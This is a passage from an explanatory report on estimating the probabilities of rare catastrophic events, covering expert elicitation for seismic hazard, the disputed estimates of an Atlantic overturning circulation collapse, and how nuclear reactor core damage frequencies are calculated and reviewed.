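The mean is 93 events per million years, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the path the experts consider least likely. If they lower the weight on magnitude 7 from 0.3 to 0.1, the mean falls to 46.

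Two studies show how much such choices matter. In the 1980s, geologists warned that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might occur elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research body, each convened experts to estimate the hazard at nuclear plants in the region. According to a National Academies review, the studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but their mean hazards for particular sites differed greatly, with Livermore's consistently higher.

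DOE (1992), a US Department of Energy standard, examined the disagreement. Livermore had used more ground-motion models, covering a wider range of opinion, and had weighted them very differently. The teams had also questioned their experts in different ways. One ground-motion expert had enough influence on the results for the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina that DOE plotted the hazard with and without that person's input. Livermore's mean hazard estimate for the site dropped significantly after its experts revised their inputs and Livermore narrowed the range of ground-motion uncertainty.

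In the mid-1990s both sides of the dispute helped look for a better procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that it sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) with the Department of Energy and the power industry's institute. The committee defined four levels of study, each more elaborate than the last. Experts in a SSHAC study act as evaluators, who consider all the data, models and methods that the wider profession has proposed and judge how credible each is, so experts with a favourite model must also consider its rivals.

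This should prevent panels from disagreeing merely because one of them overlooked a model or misunderstood a question. But SSHAC doesn't weight the experts by their answers to seed questions. The branch weights are therefore still judgments, which other experts have reviewed, and the experts who assigned them haven't been scored on how well they estimate uncertainty.

### When seed questions resemble the target

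Morgan's 2014 paper distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. If nobody knows enough, neither a good reputation nor a well-run workshop can make a prediction informed. Seed questions offer some protection, since they can reveal that an expert misjudges how much he or she knows. In an experiment described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, teachers at a technical institute scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, so the scores reflect knowledge of a field.

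An expert's score on the seed questions should carry over well to the target questions if both sets call for the same knowledge, cover similar periods and are likely to lead experts into the same mistakes. Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat came close to this ideal. Over 14 years they held more than 70 elicitations about the same hazards, so they could compare earlier judgments with what the volcano later did.

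Experts are harder to calibrate on ice sheets, because a very high sea level in 2100 depends on ice collapsing on a scale that nobody has observed. Changes in Iceland's glaciers in a single year depend on snowfall and melting that scientists have measured many times. An expert may judge this ordinary variation well and still have the wrong model of a collapse. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* also says that experts are difficult to calibrate against known data when the processes are poorly understood and the event has never occurred.

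Sixteen test questions, even closely matched ones, would provide little evidence about how well an expert judges the upper tail. If the expert is well calibrated, fewer than one of the 16 true answers on average should exceed the expert's 95th percentiles, and there is a 44 percent chance that none will. If the stated 95th percentiles are really 90th percentiles, the expert is understating the chance of a worse outcome by half, but there is still a 19 percent chance that none will be exceeded. A larger panel would not solve the problem, because all its members would be scored against the same 16 answers.

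## Probability estimates for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty surface water north through the Atlantic. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth. The heat the water gives off warms north-western Europe. A collapse would cool the region, change sea level around the North Atlantic and shift the tropical rain belts.

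As with the ice-sheet collapse that Bamber's experts considered, nobody has observed a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of an overturning collapse using temperature records, climate models and expert judgment.

### How salt could make the circulation tip

Salty water is denser than fresh water at the same temperature, so it sinks more easily. The AMOC carries salt to the places where its water sinks. If the current weakens, less salt arrives, and rain and meltwater dilute the surface. The water then sinks less readily, which weakens the current further. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback.

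In 1961 Henry Stommel showed with a very simple model that this feedback can produce a tipping point. A stripped-down version needs one equation. Let q be the strength of the flow, and suppose that temperature differences alone would drive a flow of 20 units. An inflow of fresh water, F, slows the current by F/q, because a slower current spends longer being diluted:

q = 20 − F/q

The equation has two solutions for each value of F below 100. The larger is a steady flow, and the smaller is the point below which a disturbed flow won't recover.

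| Fresh water (F) | Steady flow | Point of no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 84 | 14 | 6 |
| 96 | 12 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

Lowering the flow from 16 to 14 takes 20 extra units of fresh water, but lowering it from 12 to 10 takes only 4. The two solutions meet at 100 units of fresh water, and beyond that no steady flow of this kind exists. This is called a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

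### Why measurements do not give a frequency

A line of instruments called RAPID has monitored the Atlantic overturning circulation at 26°N since 2004. The flow there has declined by about 0.8 sverdrups (800,000 cubic metres per second) per decade, but *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (2026) calls the trend only marginally significant and the record too short to separate it from natural variability. *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution to the Atlantic* (2026) explains that observing lines at other latitudes are hard to combine because they use different equipment and calculations.

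A 22-year record provides almost no information about how often the AMOC collapses. Even if the chance of a collapse had been 10 percent every year, there would have been about a 10 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The distant past is not a reliable guide either. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement at a June 2026 meeting of 61 experts that the evidence for total collapses around the end of the last ice age is weaker than researchers once thought.

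### A date from early-warning statistics

A system close to a tipping point recovers slowly from disturbances. In Stommel's model, the speed of recovery depends on the gap between the steady flow and the point of no recovery, and this gap shrinks from 12 to zero in the table. When recovery is slow, the effects of disturbances accumulate and the variance rises. The autocorrelation also rises, meaning that each month's value resembles the previous month's more closely.

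Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, looked for both signs in sea-surface temperatures since 1870. They took the temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region south of Greenland, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. They used the result as a "fingerprint", a stand-in for the strength of the AMOC, and described it with this equation:

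dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB

X is the fingerprint and dX is its change over a short time dt. The last term adds random shocks of size σ, and A and m set the scale and position of the curve. Here λ is the distance to the tipping point, not the climate feedback parameter. It starts out negative, and the circulation tips when it reaches zero. Small disturbances die away at a rate of 2√(A|λ|), and the variance is inversely proportional to that rate. If λ falls to a quarter of its original size, recovery takes twice as long and the variance doubles. If the equation is right, the growth in variance and autocorrelation shows how fast λ is approaching zero.

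Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that λ was constant until 1924 and has moved towards zero at a constant rate since then. At that rate, λ would reach zero in 2057 according to one estimation method and in 2065 according to another. They preferred the second estimate on statistical grounds, and its 95 percent interval is 2037 to 2109.

In a preprint from April 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that the circulation would collapse in 2057, with an interval of 2034 to 2128. Before the article was published that July, a referee who recommended it called it ill-advised to state "around 2057", according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The published article gave an interval of 2025 to 2095. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen later found a coding error that had shifted the preferred date by eight years, and the journal published an *Author Correction* (2025).

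### How far the date moves

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested the assumptions behind the date. *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse* (Morr, Boers and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the tests with the corrected code. The two teams overlap, so their criticisms are not independent. Niklas Boers, a member of both, had earlier reported warning signals himself, so the teams are not hostile to the idea of a weakening AMOC.

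The result depends heavily on the choice of fingerprint. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global average because the far north warms faster than the rest of the planet, and because this best matched a handful of ship-based measurements of the AMOC. Morr and colleagues found that the Pacific at similar latitudes had warmed only about as fast as the global average, and that the ship data gave no compelling reason to depart from the usual practice of subtracting the average once. When they also corrected the weighting of grid cells and left out those covered by sea ice, the fingerprint no longer passed the original test for a significant rise in variance and autocorrelation. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* (2026) also reports that the link between the AMOC and the temperature of the fingerprint region changes over time in several climate models.

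The temperature record can create a false signal. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used fills the gaps with values close to the average. This lowers the variance in the early record, so part of the later rise in variance comes from better coverage. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to the same fingerprint in another dataset and got a collapse date after the year 3000. With other fingerprints, some dates fell after 4700 and others were infinite.

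The straight line is also an assumption about future emissions. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown roughly in a straight line since 1850, but Ben-Yami and colleagues note that it will keep doing so only under an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use. The equation also treats the random shocks as unrelated from month to month. When Ben-Yami and colleagues simulated a system that could not tip but whose shocks became more persistent over time, the preferred method still predicted a collapse date every time.

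Every version of the equation has a tipping point, so the method can estimate when the AMOC will tip but not whether it will. Morr and colleagues added a cubic term so the equation could describe either a tipping point or a smooth decline. The new equation fitted the temperatures at least as well, and its best fit had no tipping point. They then generated artificial records from this smooth decline and analysed them with the original method, which mostly predicted a collapse around the middle of this century.

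Another, less visible assumption was a penalty that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen added to the calculation to stop A from becoming very small. Morr and colleagues showed that this penalty works like a strong prior. The table shows how the result changes with this and other choices.

| Calculation | Best or median date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected original | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Subtracting the global average once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
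| Subtracting it three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |
| Weak prior on A instead of the penalty | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| No penalty, original code | – | 2042–2834 |
| Equation with a cubic term | No tipping | – |

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen reported the second and third rows themselves, so readers could already see that the choice of fingerprint affected the estimate. They also said that their interval held only if the model was approximately correct. But the interval is too narrow even if the model is correct. When Morr and colleagues applied the method to simulated systems that would tip in 2174, about 15 percent of the intervals ended by 2109.

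The interval is also not a 95 percent probability that the AMOC will tip between 2037 and 2109. To get that probability, an analyst would need a prior for the tipping date and another for whether a tipping point exists. The equation gives zero probability to a future in which the AMOC does not tip.

The early-warning signs could still be informative even if the estimated collapse date is not. Ben-Yami and colleagues think that the loss of stability remains significant when they allow for errors in the data, although the same errors widen the range of possible dates to between 2050 and infinity. Participants in the June workshop were mostly less confident, and broadly agreed that these statistics are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse in a fully coupled climate model* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014)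 reports that, when the circulation was pushed to collapse in a climate model, the signs appeared up to 250 years in advance, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

### What the simulations do

Climate models calculate ocean currents from physical equations, so their users don't have to assume a tipping point. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 CMIP6 models after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide and, in seven of them, the effect of adding 0.3 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic. Ninety years after the quadrupling, the AMOC had weakened by 20 to 81 percent and levelled off, but it had not stopped in any model.

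Strong winds around Antarctica pull deep water up to the surface, and an equal amount has to sink somewhere else. If it stops sinking in the Atlantic, it must sink in the Pacific instead. A Pacific overturning developed in almost all the models, but it was too weak to balance the Antarctic upwelling, so some water kept sinking in the Atlantic. Baker and colleagues concluded that a collapse this century is unlikely.

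Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, followed ten models of the same generation to 2300 or 2500. In winter, surface water in the far north normally mixes down to about a kilometre. In the runs that ended in a shutdown, this mixing collapsed around the middle of the twenty-first century, and the deep part of the AMOC faded over the following decades. Mixing has its own feedback, because once it stops, fresh water builds up at the surface and makes mixing harder to restart.

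| Emissions | Extended simulations that shut down | Share of all model runs heading for shutdown by 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| High | All 9 models | 70% |
| Intermediate | 2 of 14 runs of one model, 0 of 5 of another | 37% |
| Low | 2 of 9 models | 25% |

The last column, which Drijfhout and colleagues clarified in a corrigendum, is partly extrapolated because most models had not been run beyond 2100. In every extended run where the AMOC fell below about 10 Sv by 2100, it later shut down, so the researchers assumed it would also shut down in the other runs below 10 Sv. They consider this rule cautious because the AMOC also shut down later in three models where it was still above 10 Sv in 2100. As with other counts of CMIP6 models, the shares are not probabilities.

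Much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies' titles comes from different definitions and time spans. Baker and colleagues describe a collapse as a flow that weakens to zero or reverses, but their *Author Correction* (2025) makes clear that their conclusion about this century uses a threshold of 6 Sv. Drijfhout and colleagues call it a shutdown when the deep northern circulation has almost gone, even if winds still drive a shallow current further south. A modelled circulation that starts at 20 Sv and weakens by 81 percent ends at 3.8 Sv, which counts as continued circulation under the first definition but as a collapse under the 6 Sv threshold. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, who worked on the Drijfhout study, complained in *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* (2025) that the title and press releases for Baker's article were confusing.

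Newer simulations suggest that the speed of warming matters as well as the amount. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) describes runs of one model in which carbon dioxide rose at different rates. When it rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the AMOC was still stable at 5.5°C of warming. When it rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, roughly today's rate, the AMOC began to collapse at 2°C. The preprint used an indicator from the CMIP6 models to put the start of a collapse at about 2.5°C, which the world could reach around 2060. An earlier estimate was 4°C. If this is right, no single temperature threshold exists, and any estimate of the probability of collapse has to specify an emissions path.

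### Whether the models are too stable

Many oceanographers have long suspected that climate models make the AMOC too stable. Modellers adjust their models to reproduce a past climate in which the AMOC did not collapse, and most models leave out the growing flow of Greenland meltwater. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports this suspicion, reporting that models show a loss of stability like the observed one only when they warm beyond the Paris Agreement goal. This comparison relies on the same kind of early-warning statistics that Ben-Yami and colleagues say should be used with care.

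Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026) have since considered the opposite error, that models make the circulation too unstable, in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* They note that measurements show no clear downward trend, while some CMIP6 models warm too much and react too strongly to cleaner air. Either fault could cause a false collapse, or at least make one happen too early. The models' grids are also too coarse to show eddies, the swirling currents that affect where heat and fresh water go. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks argue that nobody has checked whether the models are too unstable, not that they probably are.

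Researchers have no agreed numerical correction for these biases. Instead they add a missing process or compare the models with observations or finer-grained models. For *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (2026), researchers ran one model four times with Greenland meltwater and four times without it. The meltwater reached 0.09 Sv by 2100 and more than 0.3 Sv by 2300, a high but plausible amount. It weakened the AMOC further but had little effect on how abrupt or reversible the changes were. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks propose comparing models in which the AMOC shuts down with those in which it doesn't, and comparing both groups with observations and finer-grained models. The salt feedback in CMIP6 models is not too strong on average, but it might be too strong in the models in which the AMOC collapses.

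Adding fresh water to a model by hand is also a questionable test. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) used this method to produce a collapse in a comprehensive climate model, and *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse of the AMOC* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) did so in a detailed ocean model. These experiments show that the circulation can tip in sophisticated models. But the June workshop's report recommends studying tipping under rising carbon dioxide instead, because a warmer atmosphere may weaken the AMOC mainly by reducing the heat that the ocean gives off, rather than by adding fresh water.

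### What experts have said

Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007) interviewed 12 leading climate scientists for *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation to climate change*. They asked which processes control the AMOC, how it would respond to more carbon dioxide and how a change in it would affect the climate. The team included Rahmstorf and Granger Morgan, whose cautions about elicitation appear earlier in this report.

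All 12 experts expected the AMOC to weaken. Two thought a permanent collapse was the most likely response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. For 4°C of warming by 2100, eight experts put the probability of triggering a collapse clearly above zero, and three of them put it above 40 percent. Others saw almost no danger, and an average would have hidden this disagreement.

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, questioned 43 scientists about five possible changes: a collapse of the AMOC, loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift in El Niño. The experts gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, much as Curry recommended for climate sensitivity. From the lower probabilities, the researchers calculated that the chance of triggering at least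 one of the five was at least 16 percent with 2 to 4°C of warming above 2000 levels, and at least 56 percent with warming above 4°C. These figures cover all five changes together and can't be read as the probability of an AMOC collapse.

Participants in the June 2026 workshop broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken, as Zickfeld's experts had. They disagreed about whether it has weakened since 1850, whether sea-surface temperatures reliably indicate its strength, and whether it can tip under realistic emissions. Any probability of collapse depends mainly on the last question. It had also divided Zickfeld's experts, and nearly twenty years of observations and better models had not settled it.

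### Comparing the results

| Source | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen | Reaching a tipping point | 2037–2109 |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues | The same, allowing for data errors | 2050 to never |
| Baker and colleagues | Collapse within 90 years of quadrupled carbon dioxide | 0 of 34 models |
| Drijfhout and colleagues | Northern shutdown by 2300 | 25–70% of model runs, depending on emissions |
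| Zickfeld and colleagues | Triggering a collapse with 4°C of warming by 2100 | About zero to more than 40% |

Some of these results are compatible, because the AMOC could pass a tipping point in 2065, still be flowing weakly in 2100 and shut down in the following century. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the simulated collapses are permanent switches between two stable states or long but temporary responses, and the answer would affect which of these events matter most.

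The remaining spread is much wider than for climate sensitivity, where most teams agreed on the middle of the range. With the AMOC, adding one term to an equation can change the answer from a collapse this century to no collapse. Physics constrains the simulations, since water that rises near Antarctica must sink somewhere, but it doesn't yet show which models have the right balance of feedbacks. An analyst who wants a single probability must decide how much to trust each method, and that decision will largely determine the result.

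### The IPCC's "medium confidence"

Earlier IPCC reports called an abrupt collapse before 2100 very unlikely (a probability below 10 percent) because no collapse appeared in the projections. In 2021 the panel said only that it had medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. Drijfhout and colleagues explain that the panel was less sure because the models might make the circulation too stable and because they left out meltwater from Greenland. The panel therefore did not treat the absence of a collapse in the models as proof that none would occur. Medium confidence is not a probability, so an engineer or insurer who needs a probability has to estimate it separately.

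The IPCC's wording also covers less than it seems to. The panel calls a change abrupt if it takes less than about 30 years. In the simulations that Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks discuss, winter mixing collapses within 20 to 30 years, but the deep circulation takes another 50 to 100 years to shut down. Every model could show the AMOC shutting down after 2100 without contradicting the panel's statement. To cover the risk of a later shutdown, the panel would have to assess separately whether the AMOC might pass a point of no return this century.

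Evidence on the models' biases could move the confidence level either way. One of the panel's reasons for doubt would weaken if more models confirmed that Greenland's meltwater has a limited effect. If the models in which the circulation shuts down match the observed ocean best, the case for ruling out a collapse would weaken. Winter mixing may give the earliest sign from the ocean itself, since in the models it collapses decades before the circulation does. Drijfhout and colleagues found that it has become shallower over the past 5 to 10 years in every region where deep mixing occurs, but the decline is small enough to be natural variability.

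## How a reactor accident frequency is calculated

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them, but many of a plant's parts fail often enough to measure their failure rates. A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), called a probabilistic risk assessment in the United States, combines these rates to estimate accident frequencies. Its first main result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the fuel in the core.

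Reactor analysts have an advantage over researchers who study the Atlantic overturning circulation, because those researchers have only one system and can't test its parts separately. But there are hardly any records of some of the events that matter most in a severe accident, so specialists have to estimate the missing numbers.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often it happens. They then draw an event tree. As NRC explains, each fork generally stands for a system the plant needs to respond, and each path through the forks is a sequence that ends in safe recovery or core damage.

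To estimate the chance that a system fails, analysts draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its causes. They join the causes with "or" if any one of them is enough, and with "and" if the system fails only when all of them occur. If the causes are independent and their probabilities are small, analysts add the probabilities of causes joined by "or" and multiply those of causes joined by "and".

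Suppose an initiating event happens once in 100 years on average, a frequency of 0.01 per year. The plant has two safety trains, sets of equipment that can each cool the core alone. A train fails if its pump doesn't start, its valve doesn't open, or a crew has taken it out of service. In past tests the pump failed to start 4 times in 1,000 and the valve failed to open 3 times in 1,000, and the train is out of service 0.3 percent of the time. The train's failure probability is therefore about 0.004 + 0.003 + 0.003, or 0.01. For a part that must keep running, analysts estimate the probability of failure by multiplying its failure rate per hour by the number of hours the plant needs it.

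The core is damaged only if both trains fail. If their failures are independent, the frequency is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

or one in a million. A full assessment covers thousands of sequences, according to the engineer George Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage.

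### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the two trains' failure probabilities is valid only if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. But the trains may have the same model of pump, the same maintenance crew and the same flaw in their instructions. Engineers call the failure of several components from one cause a common-cause failure.

Analysts put the dependencies they know about, such as a shared power supply, directly into the trees. They often account for the rest with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable similar components. NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to a 1990 study of five American plants, explains how analysts chose these fractions.

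If β is 0.1 in the example, a tenth of each train's failure probability of 0.01 is shared. The shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009:

P(both trains fail) = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

Multiplying by the initiating frequency of 0.01 gives 10.8 core damage accidents per million years, about eleven times the first answer. Adding a third identical train would lower the frequency only to 10.0 per million years if the shared causes disable all three trains.

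The tenth comes partly from records and partly from judgment. In 1985 Karl Fleming and colleagues classified failures at operating reactors as independent or shared. For motor-operated valves they had 778 independent failures and 72 shared ones. They also had 64 independent and 43 shared "potential" failures, in which a valve still worked but had begun to deteriorate. The analysts counted each of these as a tenth of a failure:

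β = (72 + 4.3) / (72 + 4.3 + 778 + 6.4) ≈ 0.09

Counting the potential failures in full would raise β to 0.12, and ignoring them would lower it to 0.08. Analysts using these records could disagree only slightly about β for this component, unless the reviewers misclassified many failures. The project consulted two experienced analysts, who thought such misclassification was unlikely.

The data did not cover air-operated valves, so the project's own staff estimated a β of 0.1 by expert elicitation. The table shows how the choice of β would change the frequency in the example.

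| β | Where the value comes from | Core damage accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assuming independence | 1.0 |
| 0.026 | Records for service water pumps | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | Staff judgment for air-operated valves | 10.8 |
| 0.21 | Records for high-pressure safety injection pumps | 21.6 |
| 0.4 | Worst case for two batteries in an earlier study | 40.4 |

The effect on a whole plant is smaller. When NRC set every β to zero, the core damage frequency fell by 10 to about 25 percent at the four plants tested. It didn't fall further because some sequences don't depend on sets of similar components, and the known dependencies stayed in the trees. At the Surry plant in Virginia, where the drop was 23 percent, tripling every β would raise the frequency by roughly half if each sequence contains at most one β.

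### Where the records run out

The National Academies note that valves and similar parts have enough operating history for good estimates of how often they fail. Pumps start and stop in regular tests, and plants lose their connection to the grid often enough for analysts to count these events.

Large pipe breaks are much rarer. The NRC used an expert panel to estimate their frequency in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*. Analysts use the weighted logic trees described earlier for severe earthquakes and separate methods for operators' mistakes in an emergency. Experiments on molten fuel are done at a far smaller scale than a reactor core.

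Analysts also have to decide which sequences to include. A sequence nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total, just as the dripping pipe added nothing to the total in the homeowner's calculation.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

In 1957 an American government report estimated how much harm a large reactor accident could do, but experts did not then think it possible to estimate the probability. By 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission was ready to try, and it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, who proposed combining fault trees, faster computers and the growing body of operating data. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, was persuaded but wondered whether they dared attempt it yet.

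The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that core damage would occur about once in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. According to Apostolakis, safety experts had expected a much lower frequency, but the study also contradicted their assumption that any such accident would be catastrophic. The study also identified a route that traditional methods had missed, by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building.

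The study was controversial, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included earlier critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound. They could not tell whether the calculated accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's uncertainty factor of 5 was too small. They could not say what the right factor was.

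Lewis and colleagues did not object to subjective probabilities as such, without which the study could have drawn no numerical conclusions about failure probabilities. The study's experts had judged individual steps, many of them familiar, rather than guessing the chance of a core melt directly. Lewis and colleagues compared this to horse racing, where experienced people set odds that match the results well over time. They worried more about events with which nobody had any experience, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel.

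Their most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods are independent, all three fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The analysts treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the geometric mean:

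√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. The analysts had assumed the uncertainty was symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, much as a climate scientist might choose a prior uniform in λ instead of S. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

Evidence from an operating plant suggested a much smaller error for the shutdown system as a whole. During a test in Germany, operators had found the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor inoperable, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The system would therefore fail about 6 times in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate.

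The review also criticised the study's analysis of a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several supposedly independent systems, partly because the plant had broken the rules for separating cables. The last four pressure relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they had used up their common air supply. The study treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next. More data on valves would not have corrected the error, because the form of the model was wrong.

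The NRC then said that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, in a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International. The nuclear industry was less troubled by the estimate. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the mean was most likely 12 times too high, but it also found that the study had understated the uncertainty, with error bars too small by a factor of 13.

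### The expert panels of NUREG-1150

NRC published the final version of its next major study, NUREG-1150, in 1990. The analysts put many poorly understood questions to formal expert panels and documented the answers, so readers could see where the experts disagreed. Reviewers quoted by NRC called this disciplined use of expert opinion an important advance.

In Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, one expert panel considered whether extreme heat would burst a reactor's main coolant pipe before the molten core broke through the vessel. Another estimated how much iodine would escape from pools of water late in an accident.

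Six specialists estimated the probability that molten fuel would flow across the floor at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and melt through the steel shell around the reactor. NRC reports that for one case with a dry floor, three answered 1 and three answered 0. When asked to assume water on the floor, one of the three who had answered 1 changed to 0, which lowered the average from 0.5 to 0.33. Some thought the debris would spread until its thickness stopped it, while others thought it would stop when it lost enough heat.

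None of the experts put the probability at 0.5, the average of their estimates. The analysts gave the experts equal weight, so half the runs for that case assumed that the shell would melt and half assumed that it would not. Across all core damage accidents from causes inside the plant, the mean probability of early containment failure was 0.56, but it fell to 0.20 if melt-through was impossible. Someone who agreed with the experts who doubted melt-through would therefore estimate just over a third of the published probability.

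The experts also estimated the probability that molten fuel falling into water inside the reactor vessel would explode violently enough to throw the vessel's head through the containment building. Tests had typically used less than 20 kg of melt, while a large reactor could contain about 127 tonnes. The experts produced eleven separate sets of estimates. The probability was zero in two of them, and the medians of the others ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

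The combined median was about 4 in 100,000. All the experts thought such an explosion unlikely to breach the containment, and their agreement is some evidence that they were right. But if the experts are weighted equally, the one whose median was 1 in 100 would add about 90 in 100,000 to the mean. The mean is therefore much higher than the median and depends heavily on the most worried expert.

A third calculation put measurement, ignorance and judgment side by side. At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, molten fuel might fall into deep water below the vessel, cause an explosion, knock down the pedestal that supports the reactor and break the wall around it. Of the tests that dropped molten metal mixtures into water, 86 percent had produced a significant explosion. The analysts had so little idea whether the pedestal would collapse that they used a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which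 has a mean of 0.5. Two experts each estimated the chance that a collapse would break the wall, and their average was 0.17. The result was

0.86 × 0.5 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07

Only the first of these numbers came from counting outcomes, and even that one rests on the assumption that a reactor would behave like a much smaller experiment.

Most of these disagreements concern what happens after core damage, so they affect the chance of a radioactive release but not the core damage frequency. Panels also supplied some inputs to that frequency, but much more of it comes from parts that engineers can test. Judgment therefore influences the estimated harm to the public more than the estimated core damage frequency.

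### Degrees of belief and the ranking of weaknesses

In 1990 Apostolakis argued that all the probabilities in such studies are degrees of belief. On this view, a pump's failure probability and an expert's estimate of the chance of a steam explosion are the same kind of number. An analyst who uses a thousand pump tests still has to believe that the next pump will behave like the ones tested. The two probabilities differ in how much evidence supports them and how far two reasonable analysts could disagree after seeing that evidence.

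Many practitioners also think the total is the least useful result. Apostolakis says analysts do these assessments to learn how a system can fail and which failures matter most, and that very low probabilities make experienced analysts suspicious. In an early assessment of the space shuttle's power units, 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the chance of losing the crew or vehicle. A traditional review had listed 106 scenarios as critical but left out two of those 20.

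Lewis and colleagues likewise were more confident in the relative importance of accident sequences than in their absolute probabilities. The 1975 study had found that a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, was the main contributor to core melt in one reactor type. By 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected plants. They could see that the valve was worth fixing without knowing the exact melt frequency.

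An error that multiplies every sequence's frequency by the same factor changes the total but not the ranking. Other errors can change the ranking. Suppose a second sequence, with no common-cause failures, has a frequency of 5 per million years. It ranks above the two-train sequence if β is 0.026 and below it if β is 0.1. A ranking also omits any sequence the analysts missed. Apostolakis acknowledges that the assessments do not cover a plant's safety culture, and that they handle software failures and design errors poorly or not at all.

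### How regulators use the figures

The NRC brought the method into its decisions slowly. In 1995 its commissioners called for wider use of risk assessment, but only as a complement to existing rules and to "defense in depth", the practice of using several layers of protection. In 1998 the agency issued its first guidance on using risk results in regulatory decisions. Apostolakis, who has served on the NRC's safety advisory committee, describes such decisions as "risk-informed, not risk-based", because the traditional safety requirements largely remain in force.

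The NRC also uses the calculations to grade inspection findings as green, white, yellow or red, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

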